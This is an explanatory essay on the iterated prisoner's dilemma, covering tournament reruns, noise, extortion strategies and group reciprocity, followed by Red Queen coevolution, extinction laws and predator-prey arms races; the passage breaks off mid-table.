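Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that total points are an odd way to choose a winner, since football leagues don't rank teams by total goals. If the first tournament had counted matches won, tit for tat would have won none and come last. This objection is weak when the payoffs stand for offspring or money. An animal that raises three young while its partner also raises three has more descendants than one that raises a single offspring while its partner raises none.

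Their experiment with the format is more interesting. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 25%. (Amnon Rapoport is an author of the 2015 paper. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat.)

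Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but usually lost there. The published scores suggest that it lost because rivals defected at the end of the match. Both of the more successful entries scored 600 against tit for tat's 595, the result when a program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. Compared with full cooperation, those defections left their own scores unchanged but lowered tit for tat's by 5 points, which can decide a final among three programs that otherwise cooperate. The two-stage format therefore rewarded programs for lowering a rival's score. Programs could not plan such defections in the second tournament because they did not know when a match would end.

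A small change in the entries would have changed the winner of the first tournament, even under the same rules. Tit for tat earned 441 points against Random, because it kept returning to cooperation although Random did not respond to its moves. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 573. Based on the published scores, one more copy of Random would have put their program first, with 8,080 points to tit for tat's 8,009.

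Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which changing the payoffs also changed which strategy won. They suspect tit for tat would lose if a single defection could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation, but they did not test this.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost. The entrants' programs for the second, written in Fortran, survive, but the final version of the code that ran the tournament does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the old programs working again and played the tournament 25,000 times. Axelrod's report listed only four of the five match lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), so they worked out from the average that the fifth must have been 156.

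Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%. Since Axelrod ran the tournament only once, Borufsen could easily have won. His program mostly behaves like tit for tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and of the alternating defections that ruined the match with Joss. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

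Most of the other programs finished within a few places of their original rank. The main exception was the runner-up, by Danny Champion, which fell to 12th. After the first 25 rounds, Champion's program defects only if its opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and not always then. Knight and colleagues found that the surviving code never resets its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next and make later opponents look more cooperative than they were. The 12th-place result comes from a corrected version. Nobody knows whether the error affected the 1980 result, since it would have been harmless if Axelrod ran each match separately.

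In the reruns, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won before, and many designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

Knight and colleagues then added newer strategies to the original 63, testing every combination of one, two, three or four from a set of 209, in nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Knight concludes in *A new preprint* that the original field suited tit for tat unusually well and that generalising from that field is a mistake, even though these results look like strong support for the strategy. He has a point, because four newcomers among 67 programs leave the field almost unchanged.

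### Strategies for a more varied field

Putting all 272 strategies into one tournament changed the result much more. Tit for tat came 57th, and Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came 16th. Eleven of the top fifteen were strategies that researchers had found by automated search for high-scoring rules, using methods that included evolutionary algorithms. The winner averaged 2.80 points per round, compared with 2.74 for Borufsen's program.

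The trained strategies had an advantage because their makers had trained them against a large collection of existing strategies, many of which also played in this tournament. But the tournament shows that a player who knows roughly what opponents to expect can do better than tit for tat. The top strategies cooperated strongly with each other and much less with weaker opponents, which they seem to have exploited.

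*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises an earlier study in which some of the same researchers ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies under varied conditions. They found no single best strategy, but the successful ones shared several traits. The 272-strategy tournament fits this pattern, and Knight and colleagues offer the traits as a revision of Axelrod's advice.

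| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Be nice | Be nice if there is no noise, or if the match is long |
| Be provocable | Be provocable in short matches |
| Be forgiving | Be generous when there is noise |
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be simple | Cleverness is acceptable |
| (no equivalent) | Adapt to how much the rest of the field cooperates |

Two matches from the first tournament help explain why envy can raise a program's score and why the best strategy depends on the other entrants. Friedman, a nice program, never cooperated again after its opponent's first defection. Against Random it earned 598 points, 157 more than tit for tat, because it stopped cooperating with a program that would never respond to its moves. Against Downing it earned only 207 points, 390 fewer than tit for tat, because Downing would have cooperated with a more forgiving program. Friedman's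 approach therefore does better than tit for tat's in a field full of programs like Random, but worse in one full of programs like Downing. A cleverer program could try to tell the two kinds of opponent apart, as Borufsen's does with its regular checks.

That also limits what the 272-strategy ranking can show about evolution. It covers a single generation, in which the weak strategies are still there to exploit. Harrington also did well until the strategies it exploited died out. The trained strategies have better prospects than Harrington because they also cooperate with each other, but a high score against the current field doesn't guarantee a high score after their success has eliminated the weaker strategies.

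## Where reciprocity breaks down

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they had chosen. Animals and people make mistakes, and so does software that runs over an unreliable connection. Theorists model these mistakes as noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of its intended move. Even a little noise makes tit for tat perform badly.

### Mistakes

Suppose two tit for tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. They then take turns defecting, as tit for tat and Joss did in Axelrod's first tournament. A second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting until another mistake. However rare mistakes are, over a long enough match the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, down from 3 when both cooperated, and the same as if both had chosen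 their moves by tossing coins.

Generous tit for tat always returns cooperation but forgives some defections. If it forgives more than a third of them, defection becomes profitable. In a long match, a single defection against it gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If it retaliates, the defector gets 0 instead of 3 on returning to cooperation. With a chance q of forgiveness, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least 2 only if q is no more than 1/3.

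The limit on forgiveness depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives 1 − c/b as the probability that generous tit for tat forgives a defection. If b is three times c, a player can forgive two defections in three.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If two players using it are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. Each mistake reduces the pair's total by 5 points, compared with an average of 3 for two generous tit for tat players who forgive a third of defections. If one move in a hundred is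 a mistake, two win-stay lose-shift players average about 2.95 points each per round, and two generous tit for tat players average about 2.97.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that this strategy, which they called Pavlov, did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. One of its advantages is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it accidentally defects against one, it earns a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting.

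Win-stay lose-shift has a weakness: it keeps offering cooperation to unconditional defectors. With the usual payoffs, a defector playing against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as each player earns when both cooperate. If the match could end at any time, the defector earns slightly more, because the 5 comes first. Hilbe and colleagues find that win-stay lose-shift is stable in the donation game if the benefit to the recipient is more than twice the cost to the donor. No single strategy for handling noise is best in every setting, and Knight and colleagues find that several lesser-known entries to Axelrod's second tournament also do well when noise is added.

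### A known last round

The usual argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round assumes that players think ahead, but selection can produce the same result without foresight. In a population that cooperates for all 200 rounds, everyone scores 600. A mutant that defects only in round 200 scores 602, so it spreads until everyone does the same and scores 598. A mutant that also defects in round 199 then scores 600, and spreads until everyone scores 596. Each new type scores 2 points more than the residents when it arrives, and lowers everyone's score by 2 once it has spread. After 200 such steps, everyone always defects and scores 200.

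Limited memory can keep cooperation from unravelling, just as an uncertain end can. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a program with too few internal states can't count to the last round, so cooperation may survive even in a match of fixed length. In practice, unravelling can also stop early. The most successful late defectors in Axelrod's first tournament seem to have defected only in the last two rounds.

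### Harmless newcomers

Cooperation can collapse even without mistakes or a deadline. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit for tat players, because both earn the same there. At w = 0.9, a rare defector earns 14 from each tit for tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 44% of the population, the defector averages more than the 30 points everyone else earns. Defection then spreads, and it takes over if too few tit for tat players remain.

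Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that this problem affects every pure strategy, meaning any strategy that never randomises. A pure strategy specifies a response to every possible history of moves, but when two copies meet, only one history occurs. A variant can respond differently to the other histories without losing anything. If a third strategy then arrives and its moves produce one of those other histories, the variant may do better than the original.

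Tit for two tats, for example, can drift into a population of tit for tat players. Suppose a few players then appear who use suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and plays tit for tat afterwards. At w = 0.9, tit for tat earns 23.7 against them because the two players take turns defecting. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27, so it now has an advantage over tit for tat.

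A population that always defects can also be invaded. Suspicious tit for tat defects first and then copies its partner's last move. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same as they do and can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying earns 27 points against each suspicious player and 8.1 against each defector, while defectors earn 10 against either. The cooperative strategy does better than the defectors once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population.

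García and van Veelen conclude that no equilibrium of the repeated game is immune to these indirect invasions. They simulated populations of up to 1,024 programs, with no limit on how complex a program could become, and cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly. In populations above 500, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions between equilibria. More sophisticated strategies are also vulnerable, because there is always some harmless variant that lets another strategy invade. The process that generates new strategies can still affect how much of the time a population cooperates, and García and van Veelen think researchers should study that process instead of looking for a winning strategy.

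Mistakes can help make a strategy stable. If they cause every sequence of moves to occur occasionally, selection acts on how a strategy responds to each one, and variants that once did as well as the original no longer perform equally. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always defecting also meets that condition, so this stability doesn't guarantee cooperation. The cycles can also occur despite mistakes, as they did in Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations with occasional errors.

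### Extortion

Axelrod advised players not to try to outdo their partners, since doing so tends to provoke retaliation. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that can enforce an unequal split and still make cooperation the partner's best reply. They made the discovery partly by accident. Press's search program kept crashing because it wrongly assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score (Press and Dyson, 2012, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*).

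A player using one of these strategies needs to remember only the previous round. The table gives the chance that the player cooperates next, depending on what happened in that round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
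| Extortion, factor 3 | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

The odd fractions in the last row make the extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 exactly three times its partner's. To see why, take the extortioner's chance of cooperating next and subtract 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. The four results are −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0. If x is the extortioner's payoff in the round and y the partner's, each result equals

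[(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)]/26.

After mutual cooperation, for example, the change is (2 − 6)/26 = −2/13. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The average payoffs X and Y must therefore satisfy X − 1 = 3(Y − 1), whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson proved this with a determinant that equals zero, so they named the family *zero-determinant* strategies.

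Suppose the partner always cooperates. After a round of mutual cooperation, the extortioner defects with probability 2/13. After a round in which it defected, it cooperates with probability 7/26. In the long run, both cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11, and the extortioner defects in the other 4. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, points per round, and the partner averages 7 × 3/11, or about 1.91.

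The partner can't do better by resisting. If it cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it always defects, both get 1. So a partner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will tend to cooperate more and more. In the ten runs that Press and Dyson plotted with an extortion factor of 5, such a partner always ended at full cooperation, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94.

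Tit for tat is the special case with a factor of 1, which gives both players the same average. Very high factors are counterproductive because the partner's best attainable payoff falls towards 1, leaving it almost nothing to gain by cooperating. Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's average at any value from 1 to 3, but no player can fix its own average this way.

A partner that understands it is being extorted may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, even though both players lose by it. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is useless if, as in their example, the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not reconsider it.

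Experiments with people disagree about whether extortion or generosity earns more. In one by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the generous programs earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortion earned more, and suggests that participants in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn.

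### Extortion and generosity in a population

A successful extortioner has imitators or offspring, and these extortioners eventually meet each other. Each then demands three times the other's surplus. Both can get this only if both surpluses are zero, so each earns 1. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this objection in reply to Press and Dyson, whose "evolutionary" opponent was a single player adapting to the extortioner rather than a population.

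Hilbe and colleagues confirmed that extortioners don't last in reasonably large populations. With their parameter values, extortion did well only in groups of about ten players or fewer, where lowering a rival's payoff can matter as much as raising one's own. In larger groups, extortioners can help cooperation get started. They earn the same as defectors when they meet defectors, so they can replace a population of defectors by drift. Win-stay lose-shift, a cooperative strategy, can then replace the extortioners.

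Extortion does better between two separate populations, because extortioners never have to face each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts paired with faster-evolving symbionts. The symbionts gained at first, but in the long run the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus. Hosts that adapted quickly would have been tempted to defect against their newly cooperative symbionts, which would have ended the arrangement.

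Generosity has better prospects within one population. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied zero-determinant strategies that take mutual cooperation as their reference point, instead of mutual defection. Two generous players always end up cooperating fully. If a partner defects, both players score less than they would from full cooperation, and the generous player scores lower than the partner.

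Generous strategies can persist even though they accept a larger loss than their partners, because a generous player in a generous population mostly meets others like itself and earns the full reward from them. A defector that takes advantage of it earns less than that reward. Stewart and Plotkin showed that, when selection is weak, no mutant has a selective advantage over a generous strategy as long as the partner's shortfall from the full reward is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's, where N is the population size. For N = 100 this is 51%, so a generous player can lose almost twice as much as its partner without giving any mutant an advantage. In simulations that began with extortion, populations of 100 evolved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies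 as they would have by chance.

In one tournament, a generous strategy scored highly but won few matches, while an extortionate one won many matches but scored poorly. Dyson concluded that the strategy with the best score was the worst for evolution. But except in very small populations, selection favors the strategy with the higher score, because offspring depend on points rather than matches won.

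The two groups disagree about win-stay lose-shift. It dominated the larger populations that Hilbe and colleagues simulated, but Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that can displace it. They also found that selection strongly favours strategies close to win-stay lose-shift. Drift can replace even Stewart and Plotkin's robust strategies, so these results don't contradict García and van Veelen's.

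Strategies with a longer memory can combine some of these virtues. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy called CAPRI, which remembers the last three rounds. It cooperates with other CAPRI players but never lets a partner outscore it in the long run. The paper reports that CAPRI is robust in the same sense as the generous strategies, at any population size and any benefit-to-cost ratio.

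### Larger groups

In a pair, a player who responds to defection by no longer cooperating punishes only the defector, but in a larger group the same response also hurts everyone who was still cooperating. Boyd and Richerson therefore concluded in 1988 that reciprocity is unlikely to explain cooperation in sizable groups.

*Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) describes a group version of tit for tat. A player cooperates in the first round, and in each later round only if at least a threshold number of members cooperated in the round before. Each contribution reduces the contributor's payoff by c and produces a benefit b, which the group divides equally.

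Reciprocators in a group might keep cooperating only if enough members cooperate, but it is hard to find a good threshold. Suppose reciprocators make up 10% of a population that forms groups of ten at random. If they require eight cooperators, a reciprocator has about 3 chances in a million of landing in a group where cooperation continues. If they require only three, the chance is about 23%. But suppose each contributor gives up c to produce a benefit b that the group shares equally. With three contributors, each gets back 3b/10, so they lose by cooperating unless b is more than about 3.3 times c. A low threshold also lets free riders benefit indefinitely, because the others keep contributing.

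Reciprocators are more likely to spread if members of a group tend to be related. Boyd and colleagues modelled bands drawn from larger ethnolinguistic groups, using estimates of relatedness among hunter-gatherers. In bands of ten, tolerant reciprocators that started out rare could increase after a modest number of interactions, provided relatedness was not too low and contributions were productive enough. In bands of 40 with low relatedness, they needed a very large number of interactions. Even where they succeeded, they remained a minority among free riders. Strategies that required most of the band to cooperate were very unlikely to spread.

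Part of the problem may lie in the all-or-nothing threshold. In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) studied graded reciprocity, in which players adjust their contributions gradually to the group's average. Reciprocity then evolved from a much wider range of starting conditions, even in randomly formed groups of more than 100. But this doesn't mean that a few reciprocators can invade a population of defectors, which was the harder part of the original problem.

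Boyd and colleagues think punishment aimed at individual free riders explains widespread cooperation better than reciprocity does. Such punishment avoids harming the other contributors, but someone has to accept a loss to carry it out. Being in a group dilutes each member's influence. This effect doesn't depend on biology, and it also occurs in the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used with language-model agents.

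### Evidence from animals

Boyd and colleagues point out that reciprocity is very rare among vertebrates, although many of them seem to meet repeatedly and cluster a little. If pairwise reciprocity needed only those conditions, it should be common among animals that live in groups. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reciprocity. To show strict reciprocity, a biologist has to show that helping lowers the animal's own chances of surviving or reproducing, that its help depends on what the partner did earlier, and that kinship or an immediate benefit doesn't explain the behaviour.

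Manfred Milinski's 1987 experiment on sticklebacks was an early test of reciprocity. These small fish approach a predator to inspect it, and a pair can share the risk. Milinski gave single fish a mirror that simulated a companion either keeping pace or falling behind. The fish went closer to the predator when the companion appeared to keep pace, as tit for tat predicts. But a stickleback that simply prefers to stay near other fish would behave similarly, and critics doubted that the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

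Vampire bats provide stronger evidence. A bat that fails to feed for a few nights can starve, and roost mates often regurgitate blood for it. Gerald Wilkinson described this in 1984, though many of the bats in wild roosts were relatives. Wilkinson and Gerald Carter later withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, over two years. The amount of food a bat had received from another was a far better predictor of how much it gave that bat than relatedness was. In later work, bats that began as strangers groomed each other before they shared food, which limits what a bat risks on an untested partner.

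Reciprocity over longer periods is easy to miss. In 2025, Alexis Earl, Dustin Rubenstein and colleagues reported 20 years of observations of superb starlings in Kenya, a species in which some birds help others raise their chicks. The starlings preferred to help relatives, but they also helped unrelated birds, and some pairs swapped the roles of breeder and helper over the years. Much of this would have looked like one-way help in a study lasting one or two seasons.

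Sceptics such as Tim Clutton-Brock argue that many supposed cases of reciprocity have simpler explanations, including kinship and immediate benefits to both animals. Others doubt that most animals can keep track of favours or wait for a delayed return. The evidence from bats and starlings weakens the claim that reciprocity hardly exists outside humans, but it doesn't show animals playing tit for tat. Their exchanges are uneven and spread over long relationships, and a single failure to help need not end them. That tolerance probably helps the relationships last, since one mistake can set off repeated retaliation between two strict reciprocators.

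## The Red Queen: escalation between evolving rivals

Reciprocity requires two parties that can both gain by cooperating. Foxes and rabbits don't meet this condition, and neither do most parasites and their hosts. Instead, each side adapts to the other over generations. Faster rabbits leave slow foxes hungry, so foxes become faster too, and the rabbits are no safer than before. Biologists call this pattern, in which each rival must keep changing to hold its relative position, Red Queen dynamics. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice she has to run as fast as she can just to stay in place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used the image in 1973 to explain a pattern in extinctions.

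### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

Van Valen compared how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted, as the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life recounts in *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. For each kind of organism, he plotted the number of groups that reached a given age, using a logarithmic scale. Most of the plots were close to straight lines, which means that the risk of extinction did not depend on age. If a constant fraction μ of the surviving groups dies out per million years, then N₀ groups shrink to

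N(t) = N₀e^(−μt)

after t million years, and half are gone after ln 2/μ. With μ = 0.1, that takes 6.9 million years, and half of the remainder disappear in the next 6.9 million. A group that has already lasted 20 million years is as likely to die out in the next million as one that has just appeared.

*Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, 2017) reports that Van Valen had set out to show that extinction risk rises with a group's age. According to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010), he argued that species face many kinds of disturbance, and that surviving one kind gives little protection against the next. This explains why the risk doesn't fall with age, as it should if the weakest groups died out first and left tougher survivors. Much of the disturbance comes from other species, which Van Valen treated as players in a zero-sum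 game for energy, where new competitors keep replacing the losers. Each species' surroundings therefore get worse at a roughly constant average rate, even if the climate never changes.

The law applies only to groups with similar ways of life. Early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones. Several leading journals rejected the paper, so Van Valen founded his own journal to publish it.

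Evidence since then has been mixed. In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) tested the law on individual species of fossil mammals and found nearly straight lines for the six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates. But in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025) found that over the past 145 million years young species were more likely to die out, especially those less than 4 million years old. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that age made no difference to insects' extinction risk in stable periods, but that older lineages were at greater risk during a mass extinction.

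A study of marine fossils revives the argument that the weakest die out first. Older genera survive extinctions better than younger ones. To explain this, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, built a model in which each genus has a fixed, randomly assigned toughness. At each of 84 boundaries between geological intervals, the model multiplies each genus's toughness by a random luck factor, then removes the genera with the lowest results until the number of extinctions matches the fossil record. The strength of luck was the only adjustable parameter, and the model's survival rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. Letting toughness grow with age hardly improved the fit.

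This contradicts Van Valen's law, at least for marine genera, but not the idea that adaptation brings no lasting safety. In the best-fitting model, old genera are less likely to go extinct because the fragile ones have already died out, and none has become more resistant to extinction. The result also need not conflict with the one for mammals because, as Kocáková and colleagues point out, a risk that is constant for species can in theory still appear to depend on age when researchers count genera.

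Even where the law holds, it doesn't establish that an arms race is the cause, because the same exponential pattern appears where there is no arms race, as in the durations of phone calls. In 1984, Nils Stenseth and Maynard Smith used a model to show that species could keep evolving in response to each other in an unchanging physical environment, but this establishes only that Van Valen's mechanism is possible. A rival theory, the Court Jester model, attributes most extinction and the origin of most new species to unpredictable physical changes, such as shifts in climate. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) describes a compromise in which interactions between species dominate over short periods and physical changes matter more over long ones.

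### Escalation and cycling

Most biologists now use "Red Queen" for coevolution, in which two populations adapt to each other over generations. This can happen whether or not extinction rates are constant. The term now also covers a narrower set of rivals than Van Valen had in mind. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that species competing for the same resource tend to evolve apart until they compete less. A parasite can't stop needing a host, so their conflict is more likely to continue.

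Coevolution can take the form of directional escalation, where both sides grow stronger. Camellia weevils use their long snouts to bore through the wall of the camellia fruit and reach the seeds. Plants with thicker walls lose fewer seeds, so walls thicken over the generations. Weevils with short snouts then reach fewer seeds, so snouts lengthen, and thicker walls become an advantage again. Whether a weevil reaches the seeds depends on the difference between snout length and wall thickness, which may stay the same while both increase.

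In fluctuating selection, no type stays better than the rest. A parasite can infect only hosts whose genes match its own, so parasites evolve to infect whichever type of host is common. Rare host types then have an advantage until they become common.

Suppose there are two types of host, A and B, and two types of parasite, a and b. Parasite a can infect only A, and parasite b only B. Each host meets one random parasite. An infected host has half as many offspring as a healthy one, and a parasite that infects its host has twice as many as one that fails. If h is the share of A hosts and p the share of a parasites, the expected numbers of offspring are in these proportions:

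- A to B hosts: 1 − p/2 to (1 + p)/2
- a to b parasites: 1 + h to 2 − h

Starting with 80% A hosts and equal numbers of the two parasites, the shares change as follows.

| Generation | A hosts | a parasites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 82% |
| 8 | 23% | 81% |
| 12 | 10% | 39% |
| 16 | 31% | 9% |
| 20 | 82% | 9% |

At first, type-a parasites spread because most hosts are type A. This puts A hosts at a disadvantage, and they decline. The type-a parasites then run short of hosts and decline too, which lets A hosts recover. Over twenty generations, the proportion of infected hosts swings between 24% and 72% but averages about half, as it was at the start, so adaptation has left neither side better off. The swings grow in this simple version, so in a finite population one type could disappear unless mutation or migration brought it back.

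Brockhurst and colleagues add a third form, in which the victim evolves away from its enemy in any of several directions and the enemy follows. Their example is the crossbill, whose bill has to match the shape of the pine cones it feeds on.

Cycles of adaptation between hosts and parasites may help explain why sex is so common. A female that reproduces without a mate has only daughters, rather than half sons, so her descendants should soon outnumber those of sexual females. But they are nearly identical genetically, which makes them vulnerable once parasites adapt to them. Sex keeps producing rare combinations of genes, which parasites are less likely to be adapted to.

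### Experiments on coevolution

In *Running with the Red Queen* (2011), Morran, Schmidt and colleagues tested this with a nematode worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and a bacterium that can kill it within 24 hours. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise themselves or mate with males. The researchers used worms that could only self-fertilise, worms that could only mate, and worms that could do either. They kept five populations of each type under each of three conditions for up to 30 generations: without the bacterium, with a fixed strain of it, and with a strain that could evolve. They bred the evolving strain only from bacteria taken from worms that had died within a day of exposure, so it was under strong selection to kill.

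All five populations of self-fertilising worms that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations, and no other population did. Among worms that could either mate or self-fertilise, the rate of mating rose from 20% to over 70% in the first eight generations, whether the bacteria were evolving or fixed. It then stayed high with the evolving strain but fell back with the fixed one. Mating therefore helped the worms adapt to a new enemy, but remained useful only if the enemy kept changing.

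Morran and colleagues also exposed the original worms to the evolved bacteria. They died more often than their descendants did, so the descendants had become more resistant. But the descendants that could reproduce either way died from the evolved bacteria about as often as their ancestors had died from the original strain, so neither side had gained an advantage although both had changed. The researchers didn't report the frequencies of individual genotypes, so the experiment is better evidence of mutual adaptation than of the cycle in the table.

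The result doesn't extend to every parasite. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) conclude in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* that only a very harmful parasite keeps the worms mating. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) used a different bacterium in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* and found that males became less common, because the parasite harmed them more than it harmed hermaphrodites.

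Comparing opponents from different times, as AI researchers do in self-play, can distinguish escalation from cycling. Under escalation, later parasites should infect any given host better than earlier ones, while under cycling, parasites should do best against hosts from about their own time. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues made this comparison in 2007 with water fleas and a bacterial parasite, *Pasteuria ramosa*, both of which leave dormant stages in pond mud. They revived fleas and parasites from dated layers of sediment, then exposed the fleas to parasites from the same layer, an earlier layer and a later layer. On average, parasites from the same layer infected the most fleas. The parasite had adapted to its host within a few years, but its overall ability to infect hosts changed little over the decades. Solé counts this among the clearest demonstrations that rare types have the advantage.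 However, the harm each infection did to the fleas rose steadily, so the pattern was not pure cycling.

One pair of rivals can also switch from escalation to cycling. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. In a rich liquid medium, the bacteria at first became resistant to more and more phages, and the phages became able to infect more and more bacteria. But each added resistance made the bacteria grow less well. As these growth losses built up, escalation gave way to cycling, in which new types replaced old ones without being more resistant or infectious overall. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces growth more, the same bacteria and phages cycled from the start.

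### Unequal stakes

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed the *life-dinner principle* to explain which side should win an evolutionary arms race between predator and prey. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. A fox that inherits slightly slower legs may still raise cubs, so the mutation can persist in foxes for longer than a similar one would in rabbits. Selection for speed should therefore be stronger on rabbits, which should tend to stay ahead.

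A predator's diet also affects the arms race. If foxes eat many kinds of prey, they are under little pressure to match an improvement in rabbits, because they can eat something else. *Evolutionary arms races and life* (Wadhawan, 2013) summarises the argument that specialist predators are more likely to keep up with their prey.

A victim that rarely meets its enemy can be under weaker selection than the enemy. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. If they reach only one nest in fifty, a host that accepts every egg loses at most 2% of its broods on average, while a young cuckoo dies unless its egg fools the host. This is known as the rare-enemy principle. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, describes the balance between this principle and the life-dinner principle as a tug of war.

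Stakes are more equal when the prey is dangerous. The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, in its skin, and common garter snakes that live alongside it have evolved resistance. A snake that swallows too poisonous a newt can die. This probably helps explain how the newts became far more poisonous than they need to be against most predators. In some places, however, the snakes can tolerate far more poison than the local newts contain. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may come from a phase of de-escalation, in which one or both sides are losing burdensome traits.

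### How races end

An arms race can stop when further improvement would do more harm than good. A rabbit that put all its energy into its leg muscles would have none left for breeding. Both sides may then reach a stalemate, or one side may lose a defence that does it more harm than good, which allows the other to de-escalate too. Brockhurst and colleagues note that biologists have documented escalation much better than de-escalation, although wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them show signs of both.

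A race can also end when one side disappears, as the self-fertilising worms did. A parasite that wipes out its only host dies with it. Hosts sometimes evolve a defence that eliminates the parasite, and a parasite may become too rare to spread. Parasites that can switch hosts are more likely to last, and each switch starts another race. Brockhurst and colleagues expect evolution to be fastest early in a race, when neither side has adapted to the other.

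A stalemate can leave both sides worse off than if the race had never begun. Trees compete for light by growing taller, but height helps a tree only if it is taller than its neighbours. Suppose two trees share 10 units of light. If they are the same height, each gets 5. If one is tall and the other short, the tall one gets 9 and the short one gets 1. Growing a tall trunk uses up 3 units.

| | Other stays short | Other grows tall |
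|---|---|---|
| **Stay short** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
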